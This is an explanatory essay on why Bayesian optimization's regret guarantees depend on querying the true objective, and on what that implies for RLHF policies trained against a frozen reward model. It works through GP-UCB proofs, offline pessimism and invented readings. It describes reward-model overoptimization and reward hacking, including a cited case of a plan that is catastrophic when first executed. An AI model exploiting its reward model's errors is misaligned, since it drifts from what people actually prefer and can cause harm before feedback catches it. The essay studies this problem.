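# Why Bayesian optimization depends on querying the true objective, and what that implies for learned reward models

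## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Bayesian optimization finds the input that makes an unknown function as large as possible when each evaluation of the function takes a lot of time or money. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) gives choosing advertisements and learning control strategies for robots as typical uses. The method searches a learned model of the function, which is much quicker to evaluate, for the highest value it can find. There are proofs that the method does well, even though errors in the model could mislead the search.

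Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models to follow people's preferences, also optimizes heavily against a learned model, but its record is worse than that of Bayesian optimization. Ackermann and Ishida (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual problem, in which the learned score keeps rising but the language model's behaviour no longer matches what people prefer. A simple explanation for the difference is that Bayesian optimization evaluates the real function at every point it picks, and the most common form of RLHF does not.

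### Finding the hottest spot in a building

Srinivas and colleagues give the example of finding the hottest spot in a building that has sensors throughout. Each reading drains a sensor's battery, so it is better to take as few as possible. The temperature at each spot is the *true objective*, written f. Activating a sensor is a *query*, meaning one slightly noisy evaluation of f at a spot the optimizer has chosen.

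The loop starts by fitting a *surrogate*, a learned model that approximates f and takes very little compute to evaluate. The usual choice is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. It gives every spot a predicted temperature (the posterior mean) and a measure of that prediction's uncertainty (the posterior standard deviation). It also encodes the assumption that nearby spots have similar temperatures, so a reading at one spot changes the predictions for the spots around it.

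An acquisition function then chooses where to measure next by scoring how worthwhile a query at each point would be. *Work While They Sleep* (2026) gives the current textbook form, in which the highest-scoring point becomes the next query and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. Srinivas and colleagues point out that picking the spot with the highest predicted temperature is too greedy and tends to get stuck on a local peak. Picking the most uncertain spot wastes readings on places that are obviously cold. Their rule, GP-UCB, combines the two criteria by scoring each point as its predicted value plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

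In an invented example of the loop, three spots are far enough apart that a reading at one reveals little about the others: a server room (truly 25 °C), a desk by the south windows (22 °C) and a corner of the basement (19 °C). The surrogate predicts 25 °C for the server room with a standard deviation of 0.5, 27 °C for the desk with a standard deviation of 2, and 20 °C for the basement with a standard deviation of 4. Adding two standard deviations to each prediction gives scores of 26, 31 and 28.

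So the loop picks the desk, which the surrogate overrates by five degrees. The sensor there reads 22. If sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, Bayes' rule puts about 94% of the weight on the reading and 6% on the old prediction. The estimate drops from 27 to 22.3, the standard deviation drops from 2 to about 0.5, and the desk's score falls to 23.3. The basement now has the highest score, so the loop picks it next. A reading of 19 there lowers its score below the server room's, and from then on the loop picks the server room.

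*Regret* measures each of those mistakes as the true value of the best point minus the true value of the chosen point. Here it is 3 degrees for the desk, 6 for the basement and zero afterwards, so the total stays at 9 however long the loop runs. The algorithm cannot compute its regret, because that would require already knowing the answer. The proofs bound how fast the total grows. Srinivas and colleagues call an algorithm "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The name is slightly misleading, because such an algorithm may still make a fair number of wrong choices.

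### Training a policy against a reward model

RLHF optimizes a *policy*. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) defines a language model as a policy that assigns, for each prompt, a probability to every possible answer. Training usually begins by fine-tuning the model on answers that people wrote. Then people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark which one they prefer.

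Those comparisons train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's reward. The standard assumption is that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. An S-shaped logistic curve converts that difference into a probability. If the difference is 1, people prefer the answer with the higher reward about 73% of the time, and if it is 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

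The developers then freeze the reward model. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to favour answers like those that scored well. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to the model it started as. The penalty grows with the *KL divergence*, which measures (in units called nats) how far the policy's outputs have moved from that model's. It is often light. Li and Yan cite coefficients of around 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way.

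Surrogates and reward models are both used because querying the true objective is expensive. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that a reward model removes the need to ask a human about every output.

The terms "online" and "offline" can be confusing here. Coste and colleagues call the usual training algorithm "online" because the policy keeps producing new answers and getting scores for them. Li and Yan call most RLHF "offline" because the human judgements come from one fixed batch. Both uses are right, but only the second matters for the comparison with Bayesian optimization, since a score from the reward model is not a query of the true objective.

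| | Bayesian optimization | RLHF with a fixed reward model |
|---|---|---|
| True objective | Temperature at each spot | People's judgement of each answer |
| Surrogate | Gaussian process | Reward model |
| What the optimizer picks | The next spot to measure | The answers that the policy learns to give |
| What scores the pick | A sensor in the building | The reward model itself |
| Effect on the surrogate | A refit after every reading | None |

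Leaving the sensors off in the building example shows how much the last two rows matter. The surrogate is still the same Gaussian process and the rule is still GP-UCB, but with no new readings, the desk scores 31 in every round and regret is 3 degrees each time. After three rounds, this frozen version has a total regret of 9 degrees, the same as the full loop. After a hundred rounds, its total is 300 degrees, while the full loop's is still 9.

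(Human judgement is itself an imperfect measure of what anyone cares about, as OpenAI notes in its own explanation of reward models. For now it can play the part of f.)

The frozen building is a small case of *Goodhart's law*, popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's original sentence, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* reproduces, was about statistical regularities that collapse once someone tries to use them for control. In RLHF, optimizing the reward model improves the true objective for a while, then makes it worse even as the reward model's score keeps rising. This second phase is called *overoptimization*. OpenAI reports that on tasks such as summarization it could typically reach around 10 nats of KL divergence before the true objective began to decline.

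### The argument in five steps

1. An optimizer tends to pick points that its surrogate overrates.
2. A query at such a point exposes the error, and refitting removes most of it.
3. The guarantees for Bayesian optimization count on this correction.
4. Nobody queries the true objective in this way while a policy trains against a fixed reward model.
5. So the guarantees do not carry over to that policy.

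The argument removes a reason for confidence, but it does not by itself show that a policy will find and exploit the reward model's errors.

Ordinary error is enough to cause the tendency to pick overrated points, even in a good model. Suppose a hundred options are all truly worth 0, and a surrogate scores each with random error of standard deviation 1. The top score will average about 2.5, all of it error. The *AISC team report*, written by participants in the 2023 AI Safety Camp, derives the general result that even if a proxy is right on average for every fixed option, the option that maximizes it is worth less, on average, than its proxy score. Learned models make this worse, because their errors are largest where they have little data. Kumar and Geng (2021), in *Designs from data*, describe the resulting tradeoff when working from a fixed dataset. Staying close to the data keeps the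 model accurate, but finding something better than the best example usually means moving away from the data.

*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) gives the clearest account of the correction, which it calls "corrective feedback". It starts with bandit problems, in which each choice gives an immediate reward and has no later consequences. If a learner picks the action with the highest estimated value, overestimating an action will lead it to try that action, observe what it is really worth, and lower the estimate.

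Kumar and colleagues then show how this can fail in Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run value of an action partly from its own earlier estimates of what comes next. In a small simulated problem, they tracked whether error rose or fell in the situations the learner visited most. When they trained the learner on true values, error fell in those situations until the learner converged at around the 25th iteration. Training on the learner's own estimates produced long periods in which more visits coincided with more error. The learner therefore needs the true values of the situations it visits, as well as fresh experience. A policy doesn't receive true values when a frozen reward model scores its answers, even if it generates thousands of new ones.

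The second step also needs care when the query is a comparison, as in RLHF, because a comparison reveals only the difference between two answers. Li and Yan construct a case with three possible answers, one truly worth 1 and two worth 0, and analyse an existing algorithm that keeps asking for new judgements. With a probability of at least 16%, it keeps comparing the two worthless answers with each other and almost never samples the good one, for a number of rounds that can be exponentially large. The algorithm queries the true objective throughout, but the queries also have to be informative about which option is best. GP-UCB needs its uncertainty bonus for the same reason. If it only measured whatever looked best, it would correct overrated points but might never measure a point that the surrogate underrates.

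By changing which answers the algorithm compares, Li and Yan can prove that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds in a simplified model of RLHF with no prompts and a finite list of answers. I think this supports the argument fairly well, because the objective is still human preference and the surrogate is still a reward model, and a guarantee is available once the algorithm makes well-placed queries again.

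The third step rests on the proofs, in which each reading shrinks the uncertainty at the point the algorithm has just chosen. Practitioners who design proteins, robots and materials have noticed the same dependence. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) come closest to making the whole argument in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. They observe that methods which optimize against a learned model often rely critically on collecting new data along the way to limit the model's errors, and that without it the search easily finds designs with high predicted values and low real ones. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) describes the same difficulty, that the optimizer cannot query f and the search can drift into regions where the surrogate is unreliable.

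Their subject is design, not language models, but a similar problem arises in reinforcement learning. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review of the design literature, borrows the reinforcement learning term "reward hacking" to describe a search that exploits its surrogate's errors. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) draws the same contrast within reinforcement learning. With a finite dataset, an algorithm can exploit the errors repeatedly, whereas fresh data prevents this online.

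### Why it matters, and what "safe" means

There is a reasonable argument that Goodhart's law shouldn't be a problem for a good Bayesian. An agent that is uncertain about its goal, and whose uncertainty is accurate, will already have discounted the options that look too good to be true. The *AISC team report* presents this argument, along with doubts about whether any real agent could have such accurate beliefs. Bayesian optimization looks like a working example, because it optimizes a Bayesian model of its objective as hard as it can and does well. Someone could cite that success as evidence that an agent with a Bayesian model of human values could safely do the same.

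If the argument is right, the evidence doesn't extend that far, because all the successes come from systems that kept querying the true objective. The AISC team raises a similar worry about values, that there may be no reliable way to update an agent's beliefs about them after deployment. Whether accurate uncertainty would be enough without any updates is a separate dispute.

"Safe" in this argument means low regret, which is a weaker property than the word suggests. In the building, the full loop counts as a success even though its second choice was the coldest spot of the three. A wrong guess there uses up only one sensor reading. Erik Jenner's post *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* describes a case where a wrong guess would do far more harm. An agent works out a high-scoring plan without trying any of it, and the plan is catastrophic the first time the agent carries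 it out. Feedback on the outcome would correct the reward model only after the harm was done.

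## Where does the regret proof use the query?

We can test whether the guarantees for Bayesian optimization depend on queries to correct the surrogate by going through the proof. Srinivas and colleagues gave the first bounds on how fast regret grows for GP-UCB. In their simplest case, the optimizer chooses from a finite list of points, and the proof takes about a page. Much of it would also work for an optimizer that never queried the objective. The queries become essential when the proof adds up the regret from each round.

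### What the surrogate computes

D is the list of points, and |D| is the number of points in it. In round t, the optimizer picks a point xₜ and gets a reading equal to f(xₜ) plus random noise with variance v. Before any readings, the Gaussian process predicts 0 everywhere. Its *kernel*, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values at two points, so it is large for points expected to have similar values. The variance at a single point before any readings is k(x, x), which the proof assumes is at most 1.

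After some readings, the posterior mean μ(x) and posterior variance σ²(x) at any point x are:

μ(x) = c(x)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ c(x)

Here y is the list of readings, c(x) is the list of covariances between x and each queried point, and K is the table of covariances among the queried points. The term vI adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings, and the weights depend on how closely x is related to the queried points. The variance is the prior variance minus an amount that is larger when the queried points cover x better.

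The readings y appear in the formula for the mean but not the variance, so the uncertainty at a point depends on where the optimizer has queried, not on the values it found. The optimizer can therefore calculate how uncertain it will be after a query before making it, which lets it plan several queries before receiving any readings.

GP-UCB's score for a point x is μ(x) + √β·σ(x). The theorem sets β to 2 ln(|D|·t²·π²/6δ), where δ is the chance of failure the user will accept.

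### From one round to the total

The proof first shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true objective f(x) stays within √β·σ(x) of the surrogate's prediction μ(x) at every point and in every round (Lemma 5.1). This assumes that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process the optimizer starts with. Given the readings so far, f(x) then has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The chance that it lies more than c standard deviations from the mean is at most e^(−c²/2). The formula for β makes c = √β large enough that these chances add up to at most δ over all points and rounds.

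For the building with three spots, a δ of 10% gives a √β of about 2.8 in the first round, rising to about 6 by the thousandth. The example above used a √β of 2, which gave a range of 23 to 31 °C for the desk's temperature when it was really 22 °C. A band of 2.8 standard deviations runs from about 21.4 to 32.6 °C, which includes the true temperature. The theorem's β is somewhat cautious, though, and Srinivas and colleagues got better results in tests on synthetic functions by dividing it by five.

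The next step bounds the regret of a single round (Lemma 5.2). Let x⋆ be the best point. If the band holds, f(x⋆) is no higher than the top of the band at x⋆. GP-UCB picked xₜ because the top of the band there was at least as high, so f(x⋆) is no higher than μ(xₜ) + √β·σ(xₜ). The true value at xₜ, meanwhile, is no lower than the bottom of its own band, μ(xₜ) − √β·σ(xₜ). Subtracting one from the other gives:

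f(x⋆) − f(xₜ) ≤ 2√β·σ(xₜ)

So the regret is at most the full width of the band at the chosen point. This bound doesn't depend on the uncertainty at the best point, which is convenient because the optimizer doesn't know where that point is.

Up to here the proof hasn't needed a single query. Both lemmas hold for a surrogate with no data at all, or for one that someone froze after its thousandth reading, as long as the prior was right. But nothing would make σ any smaller in later rounds, so the bound on total regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. (There are selection rules for choosing well from a frozen surrogate, with guarantees of a different kind.)

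What brings the total down is that every choice also produces a reading. Each reading carries information about f, and the amount depends on how uncertain the surrogate was at that point just beforehand. Lemma 5.3 adds up the amounts:

information gained = ½ Σ ln(1 + σ²(xₜ)/v)

The sum runs over all T rounds, and σ²(xₜ) is the variance just before round t's reading. The same σ(xₜ) limits that round's regret. The wider the band at the chosen point, the worse the choice may be, but the more information the reading gives the surrogate.

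Lemma 5.4 turns this into a bound on regret. Because σ² is never more than 1, it is at most ln(1 + σ²/v) divided by ln(1 + 1/v). It follows that the squared regrets add up to no more than C·β times the information gained, where C is 8/ln(1 + 1/v) and β takes its value in the last round. The information gained can't exceed γ, the *maximum information gain*, which is the most that any T readings could reveal about f. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then converts the sum of squares into an ordinary sum, and the result is Theorem 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every T:

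total regret ≤ √(C·T·β·γ)

Dividing by T gives an average regret of at most √(C·β·γ/T), which falls to zero if β·γ grows more slowly than T. The best point so far is at least as good as the average one, so this bound also limits how long the optimizer takes to find a good point.

β grows only logarithmically, so the outcome depends on γ, and γ depends on the kernel. Srinivas and colleagues show that it grows like d·ln T for linear functions of d variables. For the squared exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions, it grows like (ln T)^(d+1). The Matérn kernel allows rougher functions, with a parameter ν that sets how smooth they are. At ν = 2.5, their bound on γ grows roughly like T^0.29 in one dimension and T^0.86 in five. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) improved on these rates, and Iwazaki (2026), in *Tighter Regret Lower Bound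 for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel*, gives a current one that works out at about T^0.5 in five dimensions, leaving aside logarithmic factors. All of these grow more slowly than T, so the average regret falls to zero in each case. A similar argument covers continuous domains, using a grid of points that gets finer as the rounds go on.

The sum works only if each reading comes from the point the optimizer has just chosen. Fresh data from elsewhere isn't enough for this proof, however much there is. Suppose the optimizer picks the desk in every round, but somebody reads the sensor in the basement. The readings still carry information about f, and γ still limits how much. But the widths in Lemma 5.3 are now those at the basement sensor, while the regret depends on the width at the desk, which never shrinks.

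### The two jobs of a query

The proof uses both the location of each query and the value it returns. The location determines where the confidence band narrows, which is at the point the optimizer has just chosen. The value moves the mean towards the true objective, which keeps the objective inside the band as it narrows.

If we refit the surrogate on its own prediction as though it were a real sensor reading, σ shrinks exactly as it would after a real query, because the variance formula depends only on the query locations. The mean doesn't change, because the added value already equals it. After a few rounds of this, the surrogate is very confident but no more accurate than before. Lemma 5.1 then fails, because the narrower confidence band may not contain the true objective. This is why a reward model's score can't replace a human judgement in the proof.

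*Uncertainty sampling* separates the two jobs more usefully. It always queries the point with the largest σ, so it can choose every location before seeing any values. It uses the values only at the end, to recommend one point. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi, 2026) explains that this recommendation comes with a near-optimal guarantee. But the total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because the method never uses the values to avoid bad points. That may be fine if only the final recommendation matters, but if each query has consequences of its own, the optimizer needs to use the values as they come in.

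### One point in numbers

Suppose GP-UCB repeatedly queries one point, and the value there is unrelated to the value anywhere else. The prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and √β is fixed at 2 for simplicity. After n queries, the posterior variance at that point is σ² = 1/(1 + 10n). Lemma 5.2 then limits the regret of choosing the point again to 4σ.

| Queries so far | Standard deviation σ | Most the next choice of this point can cost | Information gained (nats) |
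|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 3.5 |

Over the first hundred rounds, the limits add up to about 27. Without queries, σ stays at 1 and the limit stays at 4 in every round, so the total is 400.

Querying the true objective also corrects the mean. Suppose the surrogate overrates this point, predicting 0 when the true value is −1.5. If the readings average −1.5, the prediction moves to −1.36 after one query and −1.49 after ten. The band extends 0.6 either side of the prediction after one query and 0.2 after ten, so it contains the true value both times. Ten readings generated by the surrogate itself would make the band just as narrow but leave it centred on 0. It would run from −0.2 to 0.2, and the true value would lie about fifteen standard deviations from the prediction.

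The total grows slowly because each reading adds less information than the one before. The last column of the table shows that the first reading provides 1.2 nats and the tenth only 0.05, because by then there is little left to learn about this point. Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, gives the same formula for an optimizer that makes every query in one place, and uses the idea to sharpen the 2010 result. GP-UCB's queries tend to cluster around the maximum, so they gather much less information than γ allows, and the bound on regret can be lower. For the squared exponential kernel in any fixed dimension d, the new bound on total regret grows like √T·ln T, while the old one had an extra factor of (ln T)^(d/2).

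### What else the proof needs

The proof requires the optimizer to explore as well as query the chosen point in every round. If the optimizer simply picked the point with the highest predicted value, the argument in Lemma 5.2 would limit the regret to √β·σ(xₜ) + √β·σ(x⋆). This bound again includes the uncertainty at the best point, x⋆, which queries at xₜ may not reduce.

A small invented example shows how this goes wrong. One option is worth 1, and the surrogate predicts this with no uncertainty. Another is worth 2, but the surrogate predicts 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The greedy optimizer queries the first option every time, confirms its value, and incurs a regret of 1 in every round, even though the surrogate doesn't overrate the option it picks. With √β set to 2, GP-UCB scores the second option at 2.5 and tries it immediately.

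Srinivas and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on temperature data from 46 sensors at an Intel laboratory in Berkeley. GP-UCB and expected improvement, a common alternative, clearly did better than the other methods, which included one that used only the mean and another that used only the variance.

The surrogate must also be able to represent the true objective, an assumption called realizability. Theorem 1 assumes a strong version, that f is a random draw from the exact Gaussian process the optimizer uses as its prior. Wüthrich, Schölkopf and Krause (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Gaussian-Process Optimization in Large Domains*, call this "typically not realistic" and say that people assume it for analytical convenience. It was a reasonable approximation in the temperature experiment because Srinivas and colleagues estimated the covariances from the first two-thirds of the data and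 tested on the rest. Someone optimizing a new kind of function would have no such earlier data.

Srinivas and colleagues also prove a version for a fixed function that isn't a draw from the prior (Theorem 3). The function must still be reasonably smooth, as measured by a kernel the optimizer knows, and the band has to be much wider. In the tenth round of the one-point example, with δ at 10%, Theorem 3 would set √β at about 260, so it mostly proves that some bound exists. Takeno and colleagues use a newer formula that gives about 4 if the function's norm, which measures its smoothness, is at most 1.

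Part of the difficulty with a fixed function is that the optimizer chooses points using past noisy readings. Its choices therefore depend partly on the noise, which makes the same readings less reliable as evidence about the points. Takeno and colleagues address this by making two copies of every reading, adding artificial noise to one and subtracting the same noise from the other. If the original noise is Gaussian and has a known variance, the errors in the two copies are independent. The optimizer then uses one copy to guide the search and the other to decide which points to recommend or rule out. With this change, a method like GP-UCB achieves close to the best possible rate, although each copy is noisier than the original reading.

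The choice of β can also undo the benefit of the queries. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) examines two ways of setting it and constructs a single fixed function on which both fail. Over a sequence of increasingly long runs, their total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even though sublinear regret is achievable for functions of that class. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which covers random draws from the prior, not every individual function. The result doesn't rule out other ways of tuning GP-UCB, such as adjusting β to the data, but it is fairly direct evidence that querying isn't enough, because both failing versions keep querying the true objective at the points they choose.

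Noisy queries also limit what any algorithm can achieve. *Tight Regret Bounds for Bayesian Optimization in One Dimension* (Scarlett, 2018) shows that when f is a draw from the prior, total regret must grow at least as fast as √T, so cutting the average regret to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many queries. For fixed functions, *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher, 2017) proves that the minimum regret is somewhat higher, using functions with a small bump hidden in one of many possible places. Iwazaki's 2026 paper closes most of the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds for the squared exponential kernel on a sphere.

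Finally, the domain has to be small enough for the query budget. Wüthrich and colleagues point out that if there are far more unrelated points than queries, every query can be at a new point and provide as much information as the first. Then γ grows in proportion to T, and the bound on average regret doesn't fall. With the numbers from the one-point example, it stays at 4, the same value as without any queries.

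They prove that slightly modified versions of expected improvement and GP-UCB can still make progress in this situation if the readings have no noise. With a million queries among 10²⁰ points, the best value found is on average about 40% of the expected maximum, whatever the covariances between the points. (For scale, a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word sequences.) That result also depends on having the right prior. For any method that ignores the prior, there is a case where a million queries find, on average, at most one part in 10¹⁴ of the maximum.

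## What remains of the guarantee when the queries stop?

A frozen surrogate still gives every point a predicted value and an uncertainty, so an optimizer can use it to make a reasonable choice. GP-UCB adds the uncertainty to the predicted value, which makes sense when the optimizer will then query the true objective at the chosen point. Once queries stop, subtracting the uncertainty is usually better.

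### Three ways to choose without feedback

Suppose the surrogate's confidence band is right, so that f(x) lies within w·σ(x) of μ(x) at every point x, where w corresponds to √β in GP-UCB. Let x̂ be the point the optimizer picks and x⋆ the point that maximizes f.

An *optimistic* optimizer picks the highest μ + wσ, as GP-UCB does. The proof's bound on a single round didn't use a query, so it still holds:

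regret ≤ 2w·σ(x̂)

This isn't very reassuring, because the rule favours uncertain points, so σ(x̂) tends to be large. In the full loop, a large σ(x̂) was useful because querying the objective at x̂ would shrink it.

A *greedy* optimizer picks the highest μ, so μ(x⋆) is no higher than μ(x̂), and the same argument gives the bound mentioned earlier:

regret ≤ w·σ(x̂) + w·σ(x⋆)

A *pessimistic* optimizer picks the highest μ − wσ, known as the lower confidence bound. This is the value it can count on if the band is right. The derivation is a single chain:

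f(x̂) ≥ μ(x̂) − wσ(x̂) ≥ μ(x⋆) − wσ(x⋆) ≥ f(x⋆) − 2wσ(x⋆)

So the regret is at most 2w·σ(x⋆), which does not depend on the uncertainty at the chosen point. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give this argument in a footnote to *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and suspect that it was already folklore. The same argument works with any other point x in place of x⋆, so the pessimist's choice is at most 2w·σ(x) worse than x. Good data on the best point is therefore not essential if there is good data on a point that is nearly as good.

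In the earlier building example, when w is 2.8, the bands contain all three true temperatures (25 °C in the server room, 22 °C at the desk and 19 °C in the basement).

| Rule | Server room | Desk | Basement | Pick | Bound on regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 26.4 | 32.6 | 31.2 | Desk | 11.2 | 3 |
| Greedy | 25 | 27 | 20 | Desk | 7 | 3 |
| Pessimistic | 23.6 | 21.4 | 8.8 | Server room | 2.8 | 0 |

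The pessimist does well here because the hottest spot is also where the surrogate is least uncertain. Suppose instead that the basement has a boiler in it and is really at 30 °C, which is still inside its band. The pessimist still picks the server room and loses 5 degrees every time. GP-UCB with working sensors would lose 8 degrees at the desk, try the basement next, and lose nothing after that. After two choices the pessimist has lost 10 degrees in total and GP-UCB only 8, and the pessimist keeps making the same mistake because it gets no new readings that could correct it.

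### What the data has to cover

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a learner has to choose a policy from a fixed dataset, have worked out this tradeoff in detail. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) starts with why the greedy choice goes wrong. If a learner estimates an action's value by averaging N noisy rewards, the standard deviation of the error is proportional to 1/√N. Suppose that two hundred actions are all truly worth 0 and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The dataset has a hundred trials of each action in one half and a single trial of each action in the other. The highest estimate will be about 0.25 in the well-tested half and about 2.5 in the other, so the greedy learner will nearly always pick an action whose only trial happened to give a high reward.

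Jin and colleagues call this "spurious correlation", because the choice and the errors both depend on the same data. If the learner had chosen its action without looking at the data, the errors would average out to zero. Their remedy is to subtract the bonus that online algorithms add for exploration. The resulting bound has the same form as the one above, but covers policies that take a sequence of actions. The loss is at most twice the sum of the uncertainties along the path that the best policy would take. The bound doesn't depend on how well the dataset covers other paths, so a dataset full of mediocre behaviour is fine if it also contains enough of the best behaviour. They also prove that in the linear case no algorithm could do much better in general, because the data limit how accurately any algorithm can estimate the value of the best path.

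For kernel models, the subtracted uncertainty is a constant times the Gaussian process's posterior standard deviation. This connects to the regret proof for GP-UCB, which adds up the information that each observation provides. In the linear case, Jin and colleagues show that the uncertainty at each step of the best path is roughly proportional to the square root of the information that one more observation there would have provided. The pessimist's bound is therefore largest when the most informative observations are missing from the data.

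Pessimism isn't always the best rule for a fixed dataset, though. Xiao and colleagues consider a set of options, each with a fixed number of past trials, and compare the worst-case performance of optimistic, greedy and pessimistic rules. All three come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result, because in the worst case the least-tested option could be either the best or a poor one, and no rule can tell which from the existing data.

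Which rule does better depends on which options past users tried. If they mostly tried good ones, the pessimistic rule picks one of those, while the optimistic rule picks something untested and probably worse. If they tried only bad ones, the optimistic rule does better. Xiao and colleagues argue that the first situation arises more easily, because pessimism needs plenty of data on only one good option, whereas optimism needs it on every worse option. If the well-tested options are a random subset of a hundred, the pessimistic rule has the better regret bound at least 99% of the time. In their simulations, pessimism also had lower actual regret in nearly all cases when there were many options, but in only half when there were two.

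They also prove that no rule can be close to the best in every case. To justify pessimism more firmly, they compare its regret with how hard it would be to estimate the best option's value, even knowing which option it was. By that standard pessimism is nearly optimal and the other two rules can be arbitrarily bad. But the standard is quite favourable to pessimism, since it allows large losses when there is little data on the best option.

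Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, go further and call the reliance on lower confidence bounds "inherently flawed" when the learner has a known prior and wants to limit its regret with high confidence. They argue that an uncertain option may turn out to be very good, in which case avoiding it leads to high regret. Suppose one option is worth exactly 0 and the value of another has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner that relies on lower confidence bounds picks the safe option. With 95% confidence, its regret is at most about 1.7, compared with about 1.5 if it had picked the uncertain option. Regret depends on the difference between the two options, and that difference is equally uncertain whichever one the learner picks. Choosing the safe option therefore gives up 0.1 on average without reducing the bound on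 regret.

But it is guaranteed a value of 0, while the uncertain option has about a 5% chance of being worth less than −1.5. Whether the guarantee matters more than the regret depends on what the learner is for. Someone who would be content with a decent, predictable outcome has a good reason for pessimism even where it increases regret. Petrik and colleagues also rely on a correct prior, and without one, the high upside of an uncertain option might be an error in the model.

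The number of corrections still to come also matters. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies a learner that begins with a fixed dataset and then gets some number of live rounds. If every option but one has been tried many times and only one round is left, an optimistic learner will use it on the untried option, even when good ones are available. Over a long run, trying that option is sensible because the result can guide later choices. The paper develops an algorithm that starts out pessimistic and becomes more optimistic over the rounds, and proves that it does nearly as well at any point as the better of the optimistic and pessimistic rules.

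Pessimism appeals to Sentenac and colleagues partly because it compares well with the *logging policy*, the one that produced the data. Other methods get a similar benefit by keeping the new policy close to the old one. The KL penalty in RLHF is one such method, because the human comparisons usually cover answers that the starting model, or something like it, would give. The penalty is rather blunt, because it applies to every departure from the starting model and not only to those where the reward model is unreliable.

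All of these bounds also assume that the confidence band contains the true objective. If the surrogate overestimates the objective at some point and assigns it little uncertainty, a pessimistic method will subtract very little there and may well pick that point.

### What happens if the model labels its own choices

Without a sensor, the surrogate could fill in the missing readings to keep the loop going, but an invented reading equal to the prediction shrinks σ without moving the mean, as in the one-point example above. The building example shows how this affects the optimizer's choices.

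With w at 2.8, the optimistic rule picks the desk and records an imaginary 27 °C. The desk's standard deviation drops from 2 to about 0.5, and its score from 32.6 to 28.4. The basement now has the highest score, so the rule picks it and records an imaginary 20 °C, which lowers the basement's score from 31.2 to 21.4. These first two choices are the same as with real sensors, but the third and all later choices are the desk, because the surrogate still predicts 27 °C there. The exploration bonus has shrunk without any new measurements, so the rule is now effectively the greedy rule.

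If the method instead picks the point with the highest lower confidence bound, each simulated observation at that point raises the bound. The method therefore favors that point more strongly every round, regardless of its true value.

Invented readings have a legitimate use. If a lab can run ten experiments at once, the optimizer has to choose all ten before any results arrive, and GP-UCB by itself would choose the same point ten times. *Parallelizing Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2012) introduced GP-BUCB, which solves this by treating the prediction at each chosen point as if it were the result. This shrinks the uncertainty there, so the next choice goes somewhere else. The real results replace the invented ones within a fixed number of rounds.

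Even this temporary pretence weakens the guarantee. *Near-linear Time Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Batching and Resparsification* (2020) points out that the upper bound may stop being valid partway through a batch. The usual fix is to widen the band by a constant factor C, which makes the bound on total regret C times larger. *On Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2019) likewise includes a term in its band to compensate for bias from the invented data.

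The one-point example shows why this fix needs real readings to arrive eventually. Ten invented readings make the band about ten times narrower, so the surrogate's band must be widened by the same factor, back to its original width, to be valid. After a hundred invented readings, the factor is about thirty. It keeps growing as invented readings are added, so no constant C is large enough if real readings never arrive.

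### Does a correct posterior need any queries?

The earlier argument that a good Bayesian has already discounted the options that look too good seriously challenges the idea that an optimizer needs queries to protect it from its surrogate's errors. The argument holds if the prior is right. The optimizer chooses x̂ using only the data so far, D, so fixing D also fixes x̂. The expected value of f(x̂) given D is therefore the posterior mean at x̂. The option may turn out better or worse than predicted, but on average it will match the prediction, however hard the optimizer searched.

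A correct posterior therefore avoids the *optimizer's curse*, the name that Xiao and colleagues credit to Smith and Winkler for this kind of disappointment.

An example shows how much this helps. A thousand designs have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone measures each design once, with noise that also has variance 1, and then has to choose one.

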